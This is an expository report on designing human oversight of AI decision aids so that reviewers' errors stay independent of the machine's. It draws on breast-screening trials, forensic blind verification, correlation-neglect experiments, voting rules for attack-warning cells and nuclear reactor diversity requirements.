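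Tie-breaking also takes time and people. The first person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The tree's accuracy also depended on the tie-breaker's skill. When a low performer judged first, the tree with a high-performing tie-breaker was 17 points more accurate than the low performer with AI advice. With another low performer as tie-breaker, the tree was about a point less accurate than AI advice. A warning center that adopted the tree should probably make its most experienced officer the tie-breaker.

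The tree can also be less accurate than the machine alone, as Berger and colleagues found in all six datasets of their earlier paper. The case for using it in those settings was that a person still approved every decision, and that it needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than a majority vote of three people.

All these results come from reanalyses of existing data, not trials of live teams. The researchers paired people who had each judged the same case alone and calculated what the tree would have decided. None of the tie-breakers knew that a case was in dispute. An officer called in to break a tie would know, and might look more carefully or become more suspicious of an attack, so the 47% figure could be higher or lower in practice.

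### Four trials in breast screening

Breast-screening programs that use two readers are a natural place to test AI as a third reader. Researchers have placed AI at different points in the reading process.

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the ScreenTrustCAD trial at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women. Neither radiologist could see the other's reading or the AI's. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it with full access to the AI's output and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Because the trial recorded who had flagged each case, the researchers could work out what different combinations of readers would have found.

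*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of almost the same design with 15,356 women in Germany. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the GEMINI study in Scotland, which kept its readers blind for longer. The AI's results stayed hidden until two people had read each mammogram and colleagues had settled any disagreement. Staff then reviewed only the cases that the AI had flagged and the routine process had cleared.

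The Swedish MASAI trial did not keep its readers blind to the software's assessment. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to AI-supported screening or to ordinary reading by two radiologists without AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reports that mammograms scoring 1 to 7 went to one radiologist, with no marks on the image. Those scoring 8 or 9 went to one radiologist who could see the software's marks, and those scoring 10 went to two radiologists, who could also see the marks. Even without marks, a radiologist who knew these rules could infer that the software had rated a case low-risk.

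| Trial | When radiologists saw the AI's output | Cancers found with AI / without | Women recalled with AI / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, AI replacing one of two radiologists | After the first readings | 261 / 250 | 1,556 / 1,629 |
| ScreenTrustCAD, AI added to two radiologists | After the first readings | 269 / 250 | 1,716 / 1,629 |
| German study, AI added to two radiologists | After the first readings | 115 / 105 | 838 / 689 |
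| GEMINI, AI added after routine reading | After the routine decision | 117 / 106 | 55 more with AI |
| MASAI, AI choosing the number of readers and marking images | While reading, for scores of 8 or more | 6.4 / 5.0 per 1,000 women | 2.2% / 2.0% |

The MASAI detection rates, reported in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, cover the whole trial, but the recall rates, from *Augmentation or erosion?*, cover the first 80,033 women. AI also reduced the number of readings in MASAI by 44%.

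The number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a negative screening result and the next screening, is a better measure of whether a design reduces dangerous misses than the number of cancers found at screening, because some of the extra tumors found might have grown too slowly to cause harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final MASAI results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a reduction of 12%. The confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial is good evidence against a large increase in misses but does not prove a reduction. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference.

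These results are evidence against always hiding the machine's assessment from reviewers. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's scans without AI, and they missed a larger share of cancers than the AI-supported system did. However, only one radiologist read the scans of most women in the AI group, so the trial provides little evidence on whether two people who see the same AI marks miss the same cancers.

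Comparisons across studies do not show which design is best. Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies covering about a million screenings. Screening found about as many cancers as ordinary double reading when AI served as an independent reader (a ratio of 0.98) and when it was used to decide how many people should read each image (1.02). Most of these studies were simulations on old images, and they used different software and thresholds.

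CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England began a larger trial in November, set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. A trial of this size could measure how often readers miss the same cancers, provided it keeps some readers blind to the AI's assessment and follows up the women every reader clears.

### Whether blind readers and machines miss the same cancers

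None of the four trials measured error dependence as a main outcome, but some published enough figures to estimate it roughly. In the German study, the average radiologist missed 27 of the 115 cancers and the AI missed 13. If misses were independent, two average radiologists would both miss about six, and a radiologist and the AI would both miss about three. In fact, pairs of radiologists both missed ten, and Lehnen and colleagues estimate that a radiologist and the AI would both have missed four or five.

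Both kinds of pair therefore seem to have made more joint errors than they would have if their errors were independent. The pair with the AI missed fewer cancers, partly because the AI was more accurate than the average radiologist. The numbers are too small to show whether the AI's errors were also less dependent on the radiologist's errors. They also leave out any cancer that both radiologists and the AI missed, so they probably understate the dependence in every pair.

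The AI and the radiologists also tended to miss different kinds of cancer. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a relatively slow-growing type. The AI missed four of 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, while the average radiologist missed two. A designer who looks only at the total number of joint errors could overlook this difference. In attack warning, a classifier might compensate well for officers' mistakes on ordinary launches but still miss the unusual launch that matters most.

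ScreenTrustCAD shows that counting only the errors someone caught can be misleading. Radiologists flagged 250 of the detected cancers and the AI flagged 246, with 227 flagged by both. If their misses were independent, all three readers would have missed only about two more cancers. But at the interval-cancer rate in MASAI's control group, a population of this size would have about 98 interval cancers within two years. Many would have been too small to see at screening or would have appeared later, but it is hard to believe that only two were visible.

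*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* gives more direct evidence that the same cancers are hard for both radiologists and AI. The newest version of the model gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed. Because the model flagged some of these, a blind machine vote could catch some joint errors by radiologists.

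Whether an AI second reader helps detect more cancers depends on what people do with its assessment. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 45,602 British women who could be followed for 39 months, so it could count cancers that appeared long after a negative result. Two human readers had both failed to flag 44% of the cancers, while one human reader and the AI would both have failed to flag 35%. The AI also flagged more healthy women, which explains part of its advantage.

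The researchers then had pairs of experienced readers settle the cases that needed another opinion. The process with two human readers then missed 52% of the cancers and the one with the AI missed 51%, so almost all of the AI's advantage had gone. The pairs had overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Their doubts were often reasonable, since the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers could check the location. But the study shows that reviewers can lose the benefit of an independent vote by overruling it.

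ScreenTrustCAD showed a similar pattern. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, radiologists in the discussion recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. Yet 22% of the recalled women in the AI group had cancer, compared with 3.4% in the other group, so flags from the AI alone led to about twice as many cancer diagnoses per flag. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious made the radiologists more likely to dismiss these cases. The signs may also have been harder for people to see.

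GEMINI gives some idea of how long it takes to review a disagreement. Staff reviewed 1,345 mammograms that only the AI had flagged for recall and spent a minute or less on about 90% of them. They found 11 more cancers, four of them in women whose mammograms colleagues had already discussed and cleared. A minute is quick enough for some attack-warning decisions, but the staff were reading familiar images and had no deadline. A very short review may also mean that the reviewer dismissed the AI's finding without considering it properly.

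### Blind verification and sequential unmasking in forensic science

Fingerprint examiners face a similar problem when they check each other's work. In ordinary verification, the second examiner knows the first one's conclusion, as happened in the Mayfield case. In blind verification, the second examiner receives the prints without the first examiner's conclusion, notes or markings, and records a conclusion before anyone compares the two. The FBI Laboratory introduced blind verification for some cases after the Mayfield error.

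Blind verification can fail if the laboratory sends only declared matches to the second examiner, who then knows the first examiner's conclusion as soon as the prints arrive. To keep the second examiner blind, the laboratory also has to send pairs that the first examiner judged not to match or could not decide on.

Linear sequential unmasking controls the order in which a single examiner sees the evidence. The psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues set it out in 2015, building on an earlier proposal for DNA analysis. It works as follows:

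1. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene alone, marks its features and records how confident they are in them.
2. Only then does the examiner see the suspect's print.
3. The examiner may revise the original markings within limits, but has to document each change, and the original stays on file.
4. Information that is irrelevant to the comparison, such as a confession, never reaches the examiner.

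This resembles having an analyst record a judgment before seeing the machine's, except that it withholds the reference print instead of a verdict. It directly addresses the kind of backward reasoning the Inspector General found in the Mayfield case.

There is good evidence that outside information can change examiners' conclusions. In a 2006 experiment, Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match years earlier, and said they were the prints from the Mayfield error. Three examiners said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the original conclusion. The experiment was very small and the suggestion unusually strong, so it does not show how often such reversals happen in ordinary work.

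In a 2015 study by Bradford Ulery and colleagues, 170 examiners marked the features of a crime-scene print before and after seeing the reference print. They added or removed features in 90% of the cases where they declared a match. Most of these matches were correct, so a change alone is not a sign of bias. But in the one wrong match, the examiner had added almost all of the matching features after seeing the reference print. A record of the original markings would let a reviewer notice such additions.

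An earlier study by Ulery's group, from 2011, gives the most encouraging evidence for blind verification. 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. They wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons of prints from different people, and wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same person. A second examiner working separately would have caught all the false matches and most of the wrong exclusions. But there were only a few false matches, and a resemblance as close as the one in the Mayfield case might still have fooled several blind examiners.

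Dror and colleagues also tested the influence of a machine's ranking in a 2012 study, by inserting altered lists of candidates from a fingerprint database into the ordinary work of 23 examiners. Examiners were more likely to declare a false match with a print near the top of the list, and more likely to miss the true match if it was lower down. A laboratory can reduce this influence by shuffling the list and hiding the scores, while still using the computer to search millions of prints. Warning software could similarly show officers its tracks in a neutral order, without a threat score. But examiners would still see only the candidates that the computer selected, and officers would see only the tracks that the fusion system kept.

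These studies are stronger evidence that examiners need protection from outside information than that either procedure reduces errors in casework. To show that a procedure reduces errors, a laboratory would have to insert cases with known answers into its casework and compare error rates before and after adopting the procedure.

Many examiners are unconvinced that they need such procedures. Jeff Kukucka and colleagues surveyed 403 examiners from 21 countries for a 2017 paper. Most thought that they were immune to bias or could reduce it through willpower, and fewer than half supported blind testing. The belief in willpower is hard to reconcile with evidence that people often don't notice when something has influenced them.

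Other objections are stronger. Examiners may need to know what surface a print came from, since a curved or dirty surface can distort it. This is a reason to decide carefully which information is relevant, and sequential unmasking allows for that. Blind checks also need extra staff to prepare the files and keep information separate, which is difficult in a laboratory with only two or three examiners. In a warning center, an officer may also need context, such as news of an announced test launch, to interpret a signal correctly. Someone would have to separate that context from the machine's assessment before the shift begins, because there would be no time during an alert.

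### What withholding costs

Withholding a good tool makes the blind cell less accurate, so it is worthwhile only if that cell catches enough of the errors that the aided cells share. An organization might sensibly keep one cell blind and let the others use the tool, especially if the tool helps them notice faint signals.

A blind cell also has to stay skilled at working without the tool. Berger and colleagues worry about this because of a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. It examined colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centers performed without AI. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these procedures before the centers introduced AI and in 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the decline. But it suggests that people who usually work with a tool may be a poor choice for a blind cell on short notice.

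A warning center could assign permanent staff to the blind cell or rotate all its officers through it. Permanent staff would get more practice with raw data and would be less familiar with the tool's usual assessments. Rotation would maintain skill with raw data in every cell, which would help if the tool failed altogether, but officers would enter the blind cell with expectations formed by using the tool. Either group would need frequent practice on simulated attacks.

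Even a well-trained blind cell is useful only while it doesn't know the machine's verdict. An officer might infer the verdict from an overheard remark, a change in the commander's voice, or people hurrying to another room. Suppose the blind cell learns the verdict in 30% of cases and then behaves like an aided cell. In the earlier example, the joint error of the mixed pair would rise from 0.44% to about 0.70%. That is still lower than the 1.29% for two aided cells, but the organization would be wrong to treat every agreement within the mixed pair as independent.

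Asking the blind cell for an opinion can reveal the machine's verdict, just as an alarm can. Having the cell report at fixed times would avoid this. If the commander prefers to consult it only when needed, sending it nine ordinary cases for every alert would weaken the hint, since only one request in ten would then follow an alert.

Pre-filtered data can reveal the machine's verdict less obviously than a label does. An unlabeled display may still show only the tracks a classifier kept, or draw them larger when their scores are higher. The blind cell then starts from the machine's selection without knowing it. If the software has discarded a real missile as noise, the cell cannot find it however carefully it looks. Before relying on a blind cell, engineers would therefore have to trace its data back to the sensor and check what each program along the way removes. They would have to repeat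 the check after every software update, because a new filter could end the cell's independence without any visible sign.

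## Combining the reports and testing for dependence

A blind cell helps a commander only if the commander knows it was blind, and a report that contains only "attack, high confidence" does not show this.

### What each report should include

To weigh the reports, a decision-maker needs to know which data each cell used, which software processed the data, what the machine's assessment was (if the cell saw it), and when the cell formed its judgment. A short header on each report could contain this information. The table shows invented headers from three cells.

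| | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Attack | Attack | No attack |
| Data | Fused picture | Fused picture | Direct satellite feed |
| Software | Fusion 4.2, classifier 7 | Fusion 4.2, classifier 7 | Separate display program |
| Machine assessment seen first | "Missile" | "Missile" | None |
| Other reports heard first | None | Cell A's | None |
| Latest data included | 02:26:30 | 02:27:00 | 02:27:00 |
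| Judgment recorded | 02:26:40 | 02:27:15 | 02:27:10 |

Cell B's report adds very little to cell A's, because B used the same software and had already heard A's report. A simple count of two votes for an attack and one against would therefore overstate the evidence for an attack. Cell C's dissent suggests a fault in the fusion system or classifier. C's own feed could also have failed, but the commander would know which systems to check first.

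The times help explain some disagreements. If cell C's data had ended a minute earlier, it might have missed a launch that the satellites had only just detected. Software versions can also help, since two posts may disagree simply because only one has installed an update.

Software should fill in most of the header, since officers may not know which version they are running and have no time to look it up. But only the officers can report overhearing another cell's conclusion. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, recommends similar records for AI-assisted safety reviews of nuclear plants. He argues that tracing each AI finding to its sources lets an organization find shared errors that reviewers would miss by checking findings one at a time.

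### Why people count repeated evidence twice

People may fail to discount a second report even when they know it shares a source with the first, an error called correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested for it in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* by asking people to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container.

Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased but imprecise estimate. One group of participants saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and reports from three intermediaries, which had averaged A's estimate with B's, C's and D's respectively. Participants knew how the intermediaries worked. In an example from Enke and Zimmermann's 2013 draft, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6.

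Participants could recover each hidden estimate by doubling the intermediary's report and subtracting 12. The four original estimates average 7.75. Averaging the reports at face value gives 9.88, because computer A then has 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. The true number was 10, so neglecting the correlation happened to help in this round. Neglecting the correlation pulls estimates too far toward the shared source, though it does not bias them in one direction on average. In attack warning, it would make a commander too confident of an attack when the shared system reported one, and too confident of safety when its display was blank.

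Enke and Zimmermann scored each person's answers on a scale where 0 meant fully correcting for the repetition and 1 meant taking every report at face value. The median score was 0.68 in the group with repeated information and 0.05 in the other group. Tripling the payments for accuracy barely changed this, and people did not improve over ten rounds. The median was 0.69 when participants traded with one another in an experimental market, so contact with others who had the same information did not correct the mistake.

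Simplifying the task did help, reducing the median score to zero. Directing people's attention to the correlation and the original estimates also had large effects, which suggests that most people can do the arithmetic but do not notice that they need to. A warning display should therefore state that "A and B share one source" rather than leave the commander to work this out from a list of software versions.

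Referring the question to a committee may not help. In *Too Good to Be True*, Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2026) studied decisions in which too much evidence pointing one way could mean the evidence was misleading, as with a flood of fake customer reviews. Participants performed poorly overall, and groups differed only slightly from individuals in accuracy.

Commanders might learn more from exercises in which two cells repeatedly make the same mistake than from a briefing about correlated errors. Laudenbach, Ungeheuer and Weber (2023) found that investors neglected the correlation between two assets when they read a description of the probabilities, but responded to it when they sampled outcomes for both assets together. Applying this to commanders is an inference from investment decisions, and no public study has tested it.

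A display can also make the problem worse by drawing attention to agreement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI model. Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw the separate verdicts it had reached from the photographs and from the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, which meant that agreement was no evidence that the overall verdict was right.

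Participants still treated agreement between the verdicts as evidence. When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share who rejected wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. The figures for wrong advice are less certain because they come from only a few cars. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with help from two AI systems. Wrong advice misled teams on 1.7% of the questions they had initially got right, but the figure was over 10% when both systems agreed on a wrong answer.

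### Four rules for acting on the reports

The commander needs a rule for acting on the reports. The simplest rules are to act when every cell reports an attack, when a majority do, or when any cell does. The next table compares these rules using the aided and blind cells from the earlier example, assuming that each cell's error rate is the same for false alarms and misses. Aided cells err on 4.4% of cases and blind cells on 10%, and the blind cell's errors are independent of the tool's.

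| Act if an attack is reported by | Three aided cells: false alarms / misses | Two aided, one blind: false alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.63% / 10% | 0.13% / 17% |
| At least two | 2.6% / 2.6% | 1.9% / 1.9% |
| Any one | 10% / 0.63% | 17% / 0.13% |

Requiring unanimity reduces false alarms but increases misses, and acting on any single report does the opposite. Replacing an aided cell with a blind one cuts false alarms under the unanimity rule, and misses under the any-report rule, by about four fifths, but it increases the other, more common error in each case. Under majority voting, the same replacement reduces both kinds of error.

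The fourth rule weights the reports by accuracy and correlation. The commander, or a program, compares how likely this exact set of reports would be during an attack with how likely it would be without one. With two aided cells, one blind cell and a starting belief of 1 in 10, this gives the following results.

| Cells that report an attack | Chance of an attack | Chance if the cells were independent |
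|---|---|---|
| Both aided cells, but not the blind one | 47% | 85% |
| One aided cell and the blind one | 50% | 50% |
| All three | 98.6% | 99.8% |

Weighting by accuracy alone would make two aided cells look far more convincing than one aided and one blind cell. With the correlation included, the mixed pair is slightly more convincing, even though the blind cell makes more than twice as many mistakes as an aided one.

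The right weights are hard to find. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) examine how people judge advisers when nobody tells them who was right. People tend to trust advisers who agree with them, particularly on judgments they feel sure of. This works reasonably well if errors are independent, because accurate people agree more often, but it leads people to overrate advisers who share their errors. Suppose an officer is right 70% of the time. An equally accurate, independent adviser will agree with the officer on 58% of cases, while one who makes exactly the same mistakes will agree on all of them and seem perfect. Warning crews rarely find out who would have been right in an attack, so their impressions of one another are a poor source of weights.

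The right rule also depends on what the commander is deciding. Let F be the harm from acting when there is no attack, and M the additional harm from failing to act when there is one. Acting does less expected harm than waiting if the probability of an attack is above

F / (F + M)

For example, if starting bomber engines needlessly does a fiftieth as much harm as leaving the bombers on the ground during an attack, crews should start the engines whenever the probability of an attack exceeds about 2%. For a nuclear response, F includes starting a nuclear war by mistake, so the threshold should be very high. It should be even higher if enough forces would survive an attack to respond later, because M is then smaller.

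The commander could therefore take reversible protective steps, such as starting engines or moving leaders to safety, on a warning from any one cell. Before considering a nuclear response, the commander could require agreement from cells that do not share a fusion system or classifier, though even that agreement would not settle whether to respond.

Even reversible steps carry risk. An adversary might see bombers preparing to take off and conclude that an attack is coming. Officers elsewhere might also treat the activity as confirmation of the original warning, so the order to take a protective step should identify the report that prompted it.

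### How much disagreement to expect

If the cells almost never disagree, they may be less independent than they seem. Sasahara and colleagues calculated how much disagreement a panel of independent advisers should produce. They count a panel as split if at least two advisers are on each side. For K independent advisers, each right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the chance of a split is

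1 − qᴷ⁻¹·(K·p + q) − pᴷ⁻¹·(K·q + p)

The subtracted terms are the chance that at most one adviser is right and the chance that at most one is wrong. Subtracting them gives the figure of about 61% for the earlier panel of 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time. If such a panel split in only 30% of cases, it would have what Sasahara and colleagues call a "dissent deficit", which can be evidence of shared errors.

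Their simulations show how much correlation could reduce disagreement. Fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time would split on about 95% of questions. Simulated panels with two levels of correlation split on 82.5% and 63%. Correlation also made unanimous errors more likely. Independent advisers would all be wrong about once in 20 million questions, compared with about once in 2,000 and once in 66 for the correlated panels.

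Easy cases can also reduce dissent. Suppose that 20 advisers are right 99% of the time on half the cases and 81% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is 90%, but they will split on only about 47% of cases, even if their errors on each case are independent. Most objects that warning officers assess are probably easy to classify, so an organization should compare cases of similar difficulty. It should also allow for differences in skill, because one weak adviser may often be the only dissenter, and a lone dissent does not count as a split.

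A normal amount of dissent does not prove independence. Sasahara and colleagues give an example of four advisers with positively correlated errors who split on 40% of cases, whereas independent advisers of the same accuracy would split on 26%.

With only a few warning posts, measuring dissent is a weak test for dependence. Three independent cells with an error rate of 4.4% would disagree in some way on 12.6% of cases, while the three aided cells in the earlier example would disagree on 9.3%. An organization would need roughly 750 cases for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. However, the test requires knowing only how accurate the cells are in general, not the right answer to each case. An organization could therefore look for early signs of dependence in routine events, then investigate them using exercises with known answers.

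### Planting errors in exercises

Stein recommends inserting errors into AI-assisted reviews without telling the reviewers, and tracking how many they catch. He would also track how often reviewers accept or disagree with the AI's findings, because a falling rate of disagreement or detection could be an early sign that they have stopped checking. A similar program for warning cells could have four steps:

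1. Engineers prepare simulated cases with known answers, including attacks, harmless launches and sensor faults.
2. They plant errors in some cases. These should include false tracks, wrong labels and real missiles that the software has dropped, because crews may respond differently to each.
3. Each cell records its answer, confidence and header before it hears from anyone else.
4. Analysts compare how often the cells are wrong together with the product of their separate error rates.

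A joint error rate far above the product of the cells' individual error rates shows dependence. Repeating the exercise with the machine's assessment hidden from one cell would help show whether the assessment is the cause.

The planted errors make the comparison harder to interpret. In the earlier example, the tool was wrong on 5% of cases, and joint errors were nearly seven times as common as independence would predict. If engineers made the tool wrong in half the exercise cases, joint errors would be less than twice as common as predicted, because each cell's own error rate would also rise. Analysts should therefore measure errors separately for cases where the tool was right and cases where it was wrong, then combine the results using the tool's normal error rate. Crews might become suspicious if they noticed how often the tool failed. Spreading the errors over many ordinary sessions would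 make the test more realistic but slower.

Even a modest claim about the joint error rate requires many trials. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no joint errors in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 1%, this falls below 5% at 299 trials, so it takes about 300 trials without a joint error to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. If one joint error occurs, the number rises to about 470. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a joint error.

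A record with no joint errors means little if the tool never failed during the test. When the tool is right, the two aided cells in the example both err on the same case only 0.04% of the time, so they would have an 89% chance of completing 300 such trials without a joint error. But they would both be wrong on a quarter of the cases where the tool failed.

Focusing tests on cases where the tool fails can reduce the number of trials needed. If the tool is wrong on 5% of cases, the cells must make joint errors on fewer than 2% of those to keep this source of joint error below 1 in 1,000 cases overall. About 150 planted failures without a joint error would show that with 95% confidence. But this calculation depends on the tool's failure rate, which is unknown for real attacks.

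Real events can provide some data on false alarms but none on misses. For misses, engineers have to rely on simulations, which may contain the same wrong assumptions as the classifier. For example, if the developers of both expected an attack to involve hundreds of missiles, the cells could pass every test and still miss a small attack.

Three hundred cases given to one crew are weaker evidence than three hundred spread over many crews, because members of a crew may repeat the same mistakes. The exercises must run on equipment with no path to the live display, or they could cause another false warning like the one in November 1979.

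### What reactor rules require

Since testing can rarely prove independence, US nuclear regulators also make designers argue for it. Computer-based protection systems in a nuclear power plant can shut down the reactor if something goes wrong. In 1994 the NRC published Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (NUREG/CR-6303). It explains why software made common-mode failure a greater concern. A software fault can affect every copy at once, whereas common-mode failures in older analog systems usually came from slow processes such as corrosion. Wyman and Johnson, in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, add that hardware failures from a common cause often happen at different times, which can give operators a chance to respond.

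In Preckshot's method, the analyst divides the protection system into blocks, assumes that blocks with a common weakness fail together, and checks whether some other part of the plant would still provide protection. This avoids having to estimate how likely the fault is. The method considers six kinds of diversity, and the table shows how they might apply to two warning cells.

| Kind of diversity | Possible equivalent for two cells |
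|---|---|
| Signal | One uses infrared data and the other uses radar |
| Software | Separate teams wrote their programs |
| Equipment | Their computers come from different manufacturers |
| Design | One uses a learned classifier and the other a fixed threshold |
| Functional | One tracks missiles and the other only checks whether sensors detect any launch |
| Human | Different people designed, tested and maintain their systems |

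In 1993, the NRC's commissioners approved a requirement that applicants analyze each postulated common-mode failure for every event in the plant's accident analysis. If a failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a different means of performing either that function or another suitable one. The applicant also had to document why the same failure was unlikely to disable this different means.

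The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, adopted in 2023, is more flexible. Applicants can use risk estimates and, with justification, rely on measures other than diversity. But if a common-cause failure is a significant risk and the applicant does not show that those measures are adequate, the plant must still have a diverse backup. The main control room must also have displays and manual controls that are "unlikely to be subject to the same" failure, unless the applicant proposes an equally safe approach. In May 2024 the NRC updated *Branch Technical Position 7-19*, its instructions to staff who review these designs.

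A warning organization could adopt the same burden of proof. Before counting two cells as independent, it could require their designers to list every shared sensor, program, supplier and training course. The designers would then assume that each one fails and show which cell would notice the failure. A reviewer outside the program could accept or reject their case. The organization would have to repeat this process after each major software change.

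Shutting down a reactor unnecessarily is expensive but usually safe, so designers can let either of two systems shut it down on its own. A commander has no equally safe response to a reported attack, because both retaliating and waiting could be disastrous. The reactor rules are therefore a good model for checking independence, and perhaps for reversible protective steps, but not for deciding when to use nuclear weapons.

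### Time, staff and disagreement

Commanders will not have time to study three headers and calculate probabilities during an alert, but engineers can do most of that work beforehand. They can list which cells share which systems and update the list whenever the software changes. The display then only has to group reports that share a source and mark any cell that has heard another's judgment. The program that groups the reports would itself be a new shared component, so it should be simple, and the original headers should remain available if it fails.

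Staffing is a harder objection. Filling one position around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or at least five people once leave and training are included. A blind cell with three positions would therefore need at least 15. Stein would limit independent review to findings where an undetected AI error would be serious enough to justify the cost. Nuclear attack warning clearly meets that standard, but routine satellite tracking may not. An organization that cannot staff a full second cell could have one officer watch a direct feed and report only whether the sensors detect a launch.

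Disagreement can also confuse the people who have to act. GAO worried about this when command posts had different displays. Tsuchiya and Baba found that wide disagreement among AI advisers confused users and made them rely on the advice less appropriately. Participants in the used-car experiment saw the disagreement but did not use it to catch more errors.

These findings are a good reason to decide in advance how to respond to each kind of disagreement. If only the cells on the shared system report an attack, for example, officers could check the direct feeds first while crews take reversible precautions. If only the blind cell reports one, they could check whether the fusion software has dropped a track. Some disagreements could go to a second person who has not seen the machine's assessment. Commanders should also know how often to expect disagreement. The mixed pair in the earlier example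 disagrees on about one case in seven, so a commander who treated every disagreement as a breakdown would soon stop consulting the blind cell.
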